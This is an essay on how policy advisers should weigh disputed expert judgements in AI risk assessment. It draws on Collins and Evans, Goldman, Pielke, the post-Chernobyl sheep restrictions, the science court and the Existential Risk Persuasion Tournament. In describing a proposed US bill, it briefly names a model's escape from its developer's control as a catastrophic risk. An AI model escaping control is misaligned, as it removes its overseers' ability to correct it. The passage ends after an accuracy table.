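# Technical experts and policy analysts in AI risk assessment: who should judge disputed technical questions

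## The question and the terms it needs

AI risk assessment estimates what harm AI systems may cause and how likely that harm is. Legislators and regulators draw on these estimates when they write rules for AI developers. Technical experts build, test or study AI systems, or do research in another science on which a risk question depends, such as virology. Policy analysts advise on rules and decisions about AI, whatever their training. Technical experts often disagree about the estimates, and many policy analysts cannot check the underlying technical work themselves. There is no settled view of what policy analysts should do in such cases.

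### One decision and its parts

At the end of 2026, the United States had still not settled whether the government should require developers to test AI models before releasing them. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft law published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, on 4 December 2026, would make independent safety testing a condition of use or deployment. The group points out that no federal law requires developers to evaluate risks before release. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from November 2026, described federal policy as largely voluntary, with several bipartisan proposals for mandatory rules not yet law. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models.

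Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated its own bill with a more exact trigger. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to block the model.

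Suppose the department does ask, because it fears a cyberattack. Some of the questions the judge must consider are factual, such as how often the model breaks into a test network with its safeguards switched off, and how often a competent attacker does so without the model. Others concern interpretation. A break-in on a simulated network may or may not predict one on a defended network, and a failed attempt may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave up too early. Two specialists can read the same log and disagree about both. There are also questions of value. Test results can't determine whether the bar should be 50 casualties instead of 5 or 500, or how many months of delay to a useful product are acceptable for an extra check.

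The usual names for the two ends of this range, risk assessment and risk management, come from public health. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which urged US agencies to keep the two distinct, describes risk assessment as using the known facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. Risk management is weighing policy alternatives and choosing among them, taking into account the assessment, engineering data, and social, economic and political concerns. For AI, assessment means estimating what harm may occur and how likely it is, and management means deciding what to do about it. The judge's factual questions fall under assessment and the 50-casualty bar under management. Interpretation belongs mostly to assessment, but as the council conceded, bridging a gap in the data can take a policy choice as well as a scientific judgement.

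### Who assesses AI risk

Laboratories test their own models. Outside evaluators test them too, often by arrangement with the laboratory, and so do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Academics publish experiments and forecasts, and think tanks turn the results into advice. New kinds of assessor keep appearing. New York, for example, has launched a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help a state office review the safety plans companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a news item from November 2026.

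AI companies nevertheless hold much of the relevant knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, gives this as a reason to let developers design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The careers of the report's contributors show how poorly the labels "technical expert" and "policy analyst" fit people. Five of its thirteen writers had moved by the time it appeared: one to California's emergency services office, two to the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, one to Anthropic, and one from an Oxford research programme to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank. A member of the advisory group had gone to OpenAI. The labels work better as descriptions of what somebody knows about a particular question, since a machine-learning researcher who testifies on engineered viruses is a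 technical expert on at most half of the subject.

### Four answers to a technical dispute

Suppose specialists disagree about whether a new model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, and a legislator's adviser has a month to write a memo.

The adviser might defer, that is, adopt the view of chosen specialists without judging their reasons. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) make the best case for deference in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. They start with the core-set, the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a controversy, perhaps a dozen people. Its members have what they call contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to the science itself. They are also slow to become certain, because they hear every counter-argument from their rivals. Outsiders become certain sooner because they learn of the dispute from summaries, which leave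 out the doubts. If that is right, an adviser who feels sure of the answer after reading three reports should be wary of that certainty.

Collins and Evans argue that scientists speaking outside their own specialism have no more technical authority than other citizens. On this view, a prize-winning computer scientist may be the wrong person to defer to on how attackers work. Deferring to the core-set, the specialists working directly on a disputed question, doesn't settle it, because they include people on both sides and someone still has to choose between them.

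To adjudicate is to decide openly which side of a technical question is right and to advise on that basis. One reason to do so is that the legislator will vote in a month whatever happens. Collins and Evans themselves stress that political decisions fall due "before the scientific dust has settled", and an adviser who declines to judge leaves the judgement to somebody else, quite possibly a lobbyist. Another reason is that an estimate of cyber risk depends on how the model behaves, how fast companies repair their software and what criminals find worth the effort, and no core-set covers all of that. An adviser who knows the record of past attacks may see that a machine-learning researcher has simply assumed the part outside machine learning. The case for adjudicating is weaker for claims deep inside the specialism, where the adviser's confidence is the kind that Collins and Evans distrust.

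The adviser could instead report the disagreement and look for a policy that works whichever side is right. Whether such a policy exists depends on the numbers. Let *p* be the chance that an untested release leads to a loss of $1 billion, let *d* be the chance that a test would catch and prevent it, and let *c* be the cost of the test including delay. On a plain expected-cost view, testing is worth it when

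*p* × *d* × $1 billion > *c*.

Suppose the worried specialists put *p* at 5%, the sceptics put it at 1%, and both accept that *d* is one half (all of these figures are invented). If the test costs $1 million, it is worth its cost for any *p* above 0.2%, so both camps should want it and the adviser doesn't need to settle their dispute. At $10 million the threshold is 2%, which falls between the two estimates, so whether to run the test depends on whose estimate the adviser accepts. At $30 million the threshold is 6%, and neither camp should want the test. Looking for a robust policy is therefore a good first step, because it shows the adviser whether the dispute affects the decision, but the adviser may not find one.

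Where it does, one option is a policy that produces better evidence. Ziosi and her co-authors describe an evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They present California's law as a way to ease the dilemma because the disclosures it requires will inform later rules, though these disclosures help less with a vote this month than with one next year.

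The remaining answer is to acquire enough technical skill to judge. It rests on what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists without being able to do its work. They originally required only enough to "interact interestingly with participants" and carry out a sociological study of them. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) went much further, arguing that a person can learn a field's language through long immersion among its practitioners, and that the resulting understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. The strongest form of their claim is that a person with only interactional expertise could be indistinguishable from a full contributor in any test of language alone. They offer this as a bold hypothesis that is hard to prove or refute.

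Collins's own experience suggests that interactional expertise is useful but slow to acquire. He began a long immersion among gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s, and in 2000 he was able to argue with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, over whether Barish could build the full-sized machines before doing more research on noise. Collins had taken the objection from a disaffected LIGO scientist. Barish answered that the prototype was already close to the required sensitivity and that the new detectors' much longer arms would supply most of the remaining improvement, a reply that Collins and Evans call potentially decisive. Collins could follow the dispute and argue one side of it only after years of immersion, which policy advisers rarely have time for. Collins and Evans also suggest that the skill decays without regular contact with practitioners, and they warn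 against people who invoke the term to license their opinions without showing how they acquired the expertise.

The four answers remain distinct even though choosing whom to cite is already a form of adjudication and no adviser can be neutral. An adviser whose memo quotes four worried specialists and one sceptic has taken a side, intentionally or not, and so has one who quotes two of each when the field divides nine to one. Collins and Evans similarly observe that politicians have to define who counts as an expert before anyone knows whose claims will win. But an adviser who picks people by a stated rule, such as "everyone who has published a test of this model", makes a judgement about persons that readers can check and contest, while one who picks people for having the right conclusion hides a judgement about the question itself.

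### Choosing between experts without being one

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can be justified in trusting one of two putative experts more than the other when they contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in their field worth relying on and will not become an expert before the decision is due. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help. In the cyberattack dispute, the two experts are a laboratory's tester, who reports that the model gives attackers little help, and an outside researcher, who reports that it gives them a great deal.

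The novice can look at the arguments the two put forward. Many of their statements will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't judge whether they are true. Goldman thinks the novice may still learn something from how each side responds to the other. If the outside researcher objects that the laboratory allowed its model a single attempt per target, and the laboratory never replies, while the researcher answers every point the laboratory raises, that is some sign that the researcher has more expertise. The sign is easy to misread, because trained debaters are also quick and smooth, and a novice may not be able to tell an answer from something that sounds like one.

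Agreement from other experts is evidence of another kind, and here Goldman has a mathematical point. Call the disputed claim H (the model gives real help to attackers), and suppose that expert X believes it. The novice should move towards H according to the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

When a second expert Y agrees, the novice multiplies by a further ratio:

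P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y follows X regardless of the truth, the further ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that X has an 80% chance of believing H if H is true and a 20% chance if H is false. A novice who starts at even odds should move to 80% on learning that X believes H, and to about 94% on learning that Y agrees, if Y is equally reliable and reached the view independently. If Y merely repeats X, the novice should stay at 80%, even if a hundred others repeat X too. A reader of an open letter on AI risk with several hundred signatures should therefore ask how many signatories ran a test, or examined someone else's closely enough to notice if it was flawed.

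Goldman's third source is other experts' appraisals of the two experts, including the credentials the two have earned. In the example, a government institute might have hired the outside researcher to design its cyber tests. A credential certifies, roughly, that its holder has mastered what the certifiers consider basic, so it is only as reliable as the certifiers. A doctorate in machine learning is also weak evidence that its holder understands criminal hackers.

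Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. The laboratory's tester may own shares whose value depends on the release, and the researcher may run a company that sells safety tests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The gap alone does not prove distortion, since companies may choose to study their more promising drugs. Goldman is more concerned about a bias shared across a whole field, such as a research community overstating its results to attract funds, because corroboration from colleagues is then tainted too. AI seems exposed to this kind of bias, since people who sell powerful systems and people who raise money to guard against them both gain when others believe the systems are powerful.

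The last source, and in Goldman's view possibly the best, is the track record. A novice who cannot judge a claim when it is made may still be able to check it later, because, as Goldman points out, a statement can be esoteric at one time and plain to everybody later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day. Similarly, if the outside researcher said in January which hacking tasks the best models would complete by December, the adviser can check in December. An expert with a proven record can also vouch for others. However, Goldman admits that a novice will only occasionally know the records of the people in dispute. There is also no record to score for a catastrophe that has never happened, and skill in predicting test results may not carry over to predicting harm.

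Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", which seems fair. Using each kind of evidence well takes some knowledge of the field, for example to notice that a rebuttal doesn't address the original argument or that two laboratories ran the same flawed test. An adviser with some interactional expertise will therefore get more out of all five kinds. They are more useful for deciding which experts to listen to, and how much weight to give them, than for settling the technical question.

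### What the adviser is for

Once the adviser has chosen which experts to trust, they still have to decide what to do with those experts' views. The most useful vocabulary for this comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who set out four roles for experts in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker* and later summarised them in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. All four are ideal types. The pure scientist does research and stays out of the decision, though Pielke doubts that such a person exists. The science arbiter answers the decision-maker's questions where science can answer them, such as how often the model broke into the test network. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred outcome, such as a law requiring tests before release. The honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify or widen the choice, and would present mandatory tests,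 voluntary tests, incident reporting and legal liability, with the likely consequences of each.

Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy. He objects to what he calls the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. An adviser who adjudicates is at particular risk of becoming one. For example, an adviser who already wants a testing law might conclude that the worried specialists are right, write that "the science shows" a serious danger, and leave the sceptics out of the memo. The legislator then cannot tell how much of the advice is risk assessment and how much is the adviser's own view of what risks are tolerable.

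Adler (2007) notes in *Devaluing Science*, a review of the book, that an honest broker is supposed to have no stake in the outcome. Few people in AI risk assessment could claim that, given where they work and where they may work next. Pielke thinks that arbitration and honest brokering are very hard for any one person in a heated political setting, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to the issue. He would give both jobs to committees, ideally authoritative ones with good connections to policymakers. A committee can at least include people with different stakes, but its organisers still have to rely on Goldman's five kinds of evidence to choose the specialists.

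## Two older disputes: sheep farms after Chernobyl and the science court

The British government's response to fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident shows how much can depend on which specialists an authority consults. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the passing cloud and onto the hills of Cumbria, north Wales and Scotland. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture measured 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, above the official limit of 1,000 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). The figures come from *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026), a chapter by a radiation-protection specialist who later researched alternatives to the government's restrictions.

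### A forecast of three weeks

On 20 June the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, told Parliament that he was banning the movement and slaughter of sheep in two areas for 21 days. According to Hansard (1986), the official record of debates, he said that contamination levels would drop before the lambs went to market, and that he would shrink the areas once monitoring confirmed "the expected fall in levels". Brynmor John, an opposition MP, said he understood that the contamination might continue for many years, and asked who would pay for testing. Jopling answered only the question about payment.

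The forecast had a sensible basis in the biology of lambs. A lamb excretes about half of the caesium in its body every 12 days, so if it takes in no more, its level after *t* days is

starting level × (1/2)^(*t*/12).

On clean grass, a lamb at 1,500 becquerels would drop below 1,000 in about a week and reach roughly 450 by the end of the ban. In a lamb that kept eating contaminated grass, the level would settle where daily absorption equals daily excretion. At this rate of excretion, absorbing about 87 becquerels a day per kilogram of meat would hold it at 1,500 for as long as the grass stayed contaminated. A three-week ban was therefore long enough only if the new grass was clean.

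Officials expected clean grass because they thought the soil would hold the caesium. The sociologist Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, traces this expectation to research on alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically so that roots cannot take it up. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so it passed from the soil into the grass and back into the lambs. Scientists had studied physical processes in peat, such as erosion, but not whether caesium could move through it chemically.

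The forecast failed in stages. In early July Jopling freed over 1,200 holdings in Cumbria but restricted the rest for another three weeks, still waiting for "the expected fall" (Hansard, 1986). On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite. The following April Jopling conceded in a written answer that the soils in the restricted area were "not binding caesium as efficiently as lowland soils" (Hansard, 1987). By February 1988 ministry officials were taking care to avoid "premature predictions" (Hansard, 1988). The government also dismissed a claim in a landowners' report because it rested on a study of American silt loam, which was not relevant to peaty hills, though the government's own 1986 forecast had made the same kind of mistake. The restrictions covered around 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and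 controls survey reports*, and the last of them stayed in force for 26 years.

### What the farmers knew

Wynne and his colleagues interviewed hill farmers in the Lake District about the advice they had received. Scientists had told them to keep lambs a little longer on the cleaner valley pastures. But hill farms are short of valley grass, and one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days", which would also harm the next year's lambs. Another, recalling an official who mentioned straw as feed, said he had never heard of a sheep that would look at it. Some farmers who followed the advice to wait lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

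The clearest case of farmers being right about a scientific procedure is a trial of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it at different concentrations on fenced plots and compared the sheep on each plot with sheep on untreated ground. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open fells would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead anyway but, according to Wynne, later abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

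However, none of this knowledge would have corrected the original forecast. The farmers understood sheep, grazing and markets, but the error was in soil chemistry, and other scientists were best placed to catch it. Some ecologists told Wynne afterwards that they had known the caesium would persist and had warned the government, but that a physicist's way of thinking dominated the official advisory system. Wynne regarded the matter as extremely complex and left it for further research. The ecologists may also have remembered private doubts as warnings once the forecast had failed.

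The farmers also disputed the source of the caesium. The farms that stayed under restriction formed a crescent near Sellafield, a large nuclear reprocessing complex where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over roughly the same area. Jopling had told Parliament that the ratio of two isotopes ruled Sellafield out. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 rises with age. It was about two to one in Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in typical Sellafield material. By Wynne's account, officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The officials had therefore overstated their case, and the farmers who blamed Sellafield for all of the caesium were also wrong.

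When Wynne's team asked sceptical farmers why they doubted the isotope evidence, many talked about the secrecy after 1957. The interviewers at first thought the farmers were changing the subject, but came to see that they were judging the claim by the record of the institutions that made it. The farmers had also watched the testing up close. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed and the monitor retested them and got the number down to three. These are fair reasons to discount an official's confidence, though they provide little evidence about where the caesium came from. Wynne explains the whole quarrel as two groups defending their social identities. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review in Times Higher Education, questions how much that interpretation adds to the facts of a false soil model and an ignored warning about fences.

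### Experts without certificates

Collins and Evans re-examined the case in 2002 as part of an argument with their own discipline. They start with what they call the problem of legitimacy, which is that the public may refuse to accept technical decisions made by a certified elite alone, often in secret. Sociologists had responded by showing that useful knowledge exists outside the elite. Collins and Evans accept that response but think it creates a problem of extension. If certificates don't determine who counts as an expert, there must be some other criterion, or there are no grounds for excluding anyone from a technical judgement.

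Their solution is to count the farmers as experts. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" because a layman is by definition not an expert, and because the phrase suggests that anybody might qualify. The farmers were a small group with long, specialised experience, and in some respects they had more contributory expertise (the ability to do a specialist field's work) than the ministry's scientists. This argument does not extend to people without that experience, such as a shopper in London or a chemist who had never worked on hill soils.

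Collins and Evans then divide a public decision into a technical dimension and a political one. People qualify for the technical dimension through specialist experience, with or without a degree, and for the political dimension as citizens or because they have something at stake. A Cumbrian farmer would qualify for both. He should have been heard on the bentonite trial because he knew how fenced sheep behave, and on compensation because the ban threatened his income. The London shopper would have a say in how much caesium in lamb is tolerable, but not in the technical question of how peat holds caesium.

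Collins and Evans also consider how the two bodies of knowledge could have been combined. It would have been enough for the scientists to learn to discuss hill farming competently (interactional expertise), without the farmers learning radiation science. Failing that, an intermediary such as a Greenpeace scientist, or Wynne himself, could have put the farmers' objections in terms the ministry would recognise. Nisbet's account of the following decades partly supports this view. Farmers helped to take measurements and discussed the results with monitoring teams, and they came to trust scientists from a local research institute who lived in the area and were open about uncertainty. In 1997 government radiation experts discussed alternatives with them, including capsules of Prussian blue, which reduces a sheep's uptake of caesium. Farmers and other interested groups rejected many of the options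 on grounds such as cost and harm to upland lamb's natural image. The restrictions therefore stayed, but the discussions had shown that the plan would not work on a real farm before anyone had to try it.

In one respect, Collins and Evans credit the farmers with more knowledge than the evidence supports. They reason that the farmers had long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland because Sellafield had been there since soon after the war. But Wynne reports that scientists had done little or no monitoring of the high fells before 1986, and that nobody had alleged contamination there. A farmer without a radiation counter could not have learned how caesium moves through grass. The farmers demonstrably knew about farming, and that knowledge mattered once officials started telling them how to farm.

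### Which specialty is relevant

Dividing technical from political dimensions assumes that somebody can say which questions are technical and which specialists should answer them, and critics deny that this is straightforward. A 2008 review in American Scientist of Collins and Evans's later book *Rethinking Expertise* argues that their theory makes sense when one specialty is unquestionably relevant, but works less well when several compete. The reviewer's example is the litigation over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that thousands of plaintiffs blamed for birth defects. Judges had to decide whether to admit evidence from epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and the pooled reanalysis of earlier studies. They could know that each field contained real experts and still not know which fields should count.

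Collins and Evans say that a decision-maker first chooses the relevant fields and then finds the experts within them, but they admit that they have "almost nothing to say" about the first step. They suggest only that a relevant field should be continuous with the work of the scientists already at the centre of the dispute, which would include hill farming and exclude astrology. This test would have been little help in June 1986, when the choice was between the physiology of lambs, the chemistry of clay and the ecology of peat. All three are respectable sciences, and it is obvious only in hindsight that the ecology of peat mattered most. In a 2019 restatement, Collins and Evans say that they aim for the "best" decision, meaning one that takes advice from the best experts available, because it can take half a century or more to learn which decision was right. That standard is reasonable, but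 a ministry that consulted excellent clay scientists could have believed it had met it.

Wynne had already made a deeper objection in his 1992 paper, that the boundary between the scientific and the social is a convention people may renegotiate. The ministry's maps, for instance, treated large tracts as uniform, while the farmers saw differences within a single valley. Whether a district average is good enough depends on its use, and one that serves a national food survey may be useless to a farmer deciding where to graze. Wynne would therefore let people outside a specialty whom the science is meant to serve criticise it and help decide what knowledge is adequate for the purpose.

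Collins and Evans can accept part of this without giving up their boundary. They cite a historical study of nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where scientists' observations of the brain followed their positions in local politics. The study shows that politics influenced the science, but not that the scientists should have consulted local politicians about the structure of the brain. Collins and Evans concede, though, that they cannot derive their boundary from facts about science alone. They defend it as part of the kind of society they prefer, one in which people with experience of an esoteric field judge what is true within it. Their disagreement with Wynne is thus partly about values, even though the boundary was supposed to keep values out. The disagreement hardly matters for the bentonite trial, since the farmers get a hearing either way. It matters more when people who will bear the consequences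 want to challenge a standard of evidence but have no specialist experience.

### The science court

A decade before Chernobyl, Arthur Kantrowitz of the Avco Everett Research Laboratory led a US presidential advisory task force that proposed a science court for disputes of this kind. Each side would appoint an advocate to submit statements of fact, and statements that the other side accepted would stand. The advocates would argue over the rest in public, with cross-examination, before a panel of scientists from adjacent fields. The panel would then publish its conclusions. *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* explains that these would have no legal force, and that elected or appointed decision-makers would still have to decide what to do.

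Kantrowitz insisted that the court rule only on facts. He wrote in *The Separation of Facts* that we depart from science when anybody's values determine which facts we accept. He also argued that people test their hopes by acting on them, while fears lead to restrictions that often prevent any test. Untested fears therefore accumulate, and a court could examine them.

Using judges from adjacent fields is a compromise, since they should know enough to follow the argument but have no position in it to defend. Collins and Evans think that research experience in one science helps a person manage work in a related one, but they warn that people often overrate this kind of borrowed authority. For example, a specialist in clay soils would have looked like an ideal judge of a dispute about caesium in peat, even though caesium behaves differently in the two soils.

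The science court came closest to a full public trial in Minnesota. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a November 1978 news report that also covers the science court, describes two electric utilities' plan for a 172-mile high-voltage line across the west of the state. Federal agencies refused to let the line follow interstate highways, where it would have been "unsightly", and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas. The utilities then proposed routes diagonally across farmers' fields. Governor Rudy Perpich's staff identified three issues: compensation, whether the utilities had followed the law, and health and safety. They thought the first two belonged to the courts and the legislature, and in March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for the third. The Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation indicated they would pay for it.

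The court never met. The utilities agreed with Perpich that it should consider only health and safety. The farmers also wanted it to consider whether anyone needed the line, what other routes existed, how the line would affect farming, and the power of compulsory purchase. They also wanted the governor to judge instead of scientists. Perpich rejected both demands in the spring of 1978.

The two sides disagreed even about what the dispute was about. An assistant to the governor said that health and safety were by far the main concerns people had voiced. Barry Casper, a physicist who later ran for office on the farmers' side, and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed protesters and concluded that the farmers talked about health partly because official procedures such as environmental impact statements gave them a place to raise it, and partly because an uncertain danger helps to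 organise a protest. They thought the farmers' basic grievance was losing land without their consent, for a public need that the farmers doubted existed. Casper and Wellstone wanted a much broader forum. Kantrowitz replied that there could be one, provided that the science court handled only the factual basis of each issue. This limit keeps the judges away from questions of value, but it gives the farmers little reason to take part, because the pylons could have gone up even if they had won every point about electric fields, and losing would not have resolved their complaint about the land.

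### Facts that experts could agree to dispute

The failure in Minnesota leaves open whether experts on opposite sides could have drawn up a list of their factual disagreements. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) reports a small test of this on a similar power line in New York State. Mazur refereed an exchange by post between Marino and Becker, two scientists who criticized the line and later became his co-authors, and four experts who thought its electric and magnetic fields were harmless.

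In their first list, the critics claimed that the fields "can" affect human biology, that they were likely to do so, and that nobody could show such effects to be harmless. Most of the opposing experts objected that these claims were untestable, since no study can rule out every possible effect. In the revised list, the critics claimed that people who lived with the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would differ from an unexposed group in growth, signs of stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. One opponent still found this almost impossible to judge, two found it specific enough to reject, and the fourth didn't comment. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding about one opponent, who denied holding a view the critics had attributed to him.

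Mazur and his co-authors call the attempt largely successful. They argue that facts need not be fully separated from values, only from blatant value judgements, because values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, do no harm. Mazur worked with six people by correspondence and published with two of them, so the trial is weak evidence of how a real court would work. It does show that hostile experts can turn a slogan into something close to a hypothesis.

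The four experts who thought the line safe, however, declined as a group to take part in a science court. One called the adversarial method "anti-science", and others feared that a public hearing would lend the critics credibility or contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Their refusal complicates Kantrowitz's argument about untested fears, because he designed the science court to test such fears and the people most confident that this one was groundless would not take part.

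The procedure worked better at the US Department of Energy, which used a version of it in the spring of 1977 to compare eleven designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for weaknesses, and a panel scored it on its physics, the technology it would need and how desirable the reactor would be. James Decker, who chaired the organising committee, told Physics Today that some critics had not taken the job seriously enough, but he was pleased overall and said that critics sometimes changed their minds when the advocates had convincing evidence. Kantrowitz thought the department succeeded because, unlike the governor, it had the power to impose the procedure. Presumably it also helped that everyone involved wanted a working reactor and no one's farm was at stake, which let the panel score even desirability without a dispute.

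### Estimating a risk and deciding about it

Kantrowitz wanted to separate the people who rule on facts from the people who choose policies. The National Research Council's 1983 distinction between risk assessment and risk management is less demanding, because it separates two kinds of question and requires no rival advocates or panel of judges. For the Cumbrian lambs, risk assessment covered how long the meat would stay above 1,000 becquerels, and risk management covered whether people should eat meat above that level.

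The council's caveat about gaps in the data applies to the three-week forecast. In June 1986 the government had no adequate evidence on how caesium behaves chemically in peat. It could borrow the results for clay and expect a short ban, or say that it did not know and prepare for a long one. If it wrongly expected a short ban, farmers who held on to their lambs would bear the losses. If it prepared for a long ban and the ban was short, farmers might sell cheaply without needing to, and the government might spend money on unnecessary compensation. Parliament and the farmers heard only the forecast, although choosing which error to risk was partly a policy decision.

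Even a routine statistical test involves a choice of this kind. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Mazur and colleagues point out that a study of radiation and cancer that came out at 6% would technically fail to reject the assumption of no effect, even though the result would suggest that radiation does cause the cancers. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. A science court could apply the 5% rule without discussing values, but it would be adopting someone else's choice about how to balance those errors.

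The end of the sheep restrictions also depended on a choice about what to measure. Under a fixed limit, lamb at 1,001 becquerels per kilogram counts as unsafe and lamb at 999 as safe. When the Food Standards Agency reviewed its policy, it asked instead what radiation dose the more highly exposed consumers would receive if the controls ended. Nisbet reports that measurements from the summers of 2010 and 2011, taken as sheep came off the hills and their caesium was at its peak, gave doses of up to 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a usual reference level of 1 millisievert. The dose estimates were risk assessment, but the measurements could not settle whether dose was a better basis for the rules than contamination. Hill farmers, their unions and radiation experts discussed the early findings and alternative forms of monitoring at a workshop in August 2010. After a public consultation,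 the authorities lifted the last restrictions on 1 June 2012.

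## AI experts and generalist forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Nobody can check a forecast about human extinction by 2100 in time to use it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether specialists and skilled generalists would agree about such risks if they had months to argue and could earn money by arguing well. The two groups still disagreed, most of all about AI. The institute has since measured which group made better short-term predictions and brought some participants back to find out why they disagreed.

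### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a series of posts about the findings, 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 were experts. The experts included published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. The 172 questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and ranged from events due within two years to the state of the world in 2100.

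Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward people whose predictions come true. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this design suits existential risk badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Also, nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore experimented with bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. This is weak evidence that the risks are low, since a person can know what others think without knowing whether they are right.

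The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Experts were more pessimistic about other dangers too, but the gap was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war.

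Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's view. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory recommends, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when any embarrassing correction is decades away. In support, they report that participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others would be. The overestimate does suggest that these participants talk mostly to people who agree with them. The extreme long-run forecasts are more ambiguous, because someone who sincerely believes AI will become dangerous only later would also make them.

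Participants offered more mundane explanations in comments on the institute's announcement. One doubted that they had ever had a mind-changing conversation in a written comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. Another said that their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question.

The comments also give reasons to doubt that the 3% figure represents the opinion of AI researchers in general. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the institute's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The wording of a question can also affect estimates. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead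 of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, but gave reasons rather than data.

### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. On these, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations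 below the median participant.

The experts did better than the generalist forecasters on AI. Four questions covered results that AI systems had reached by July 2025: scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

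| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
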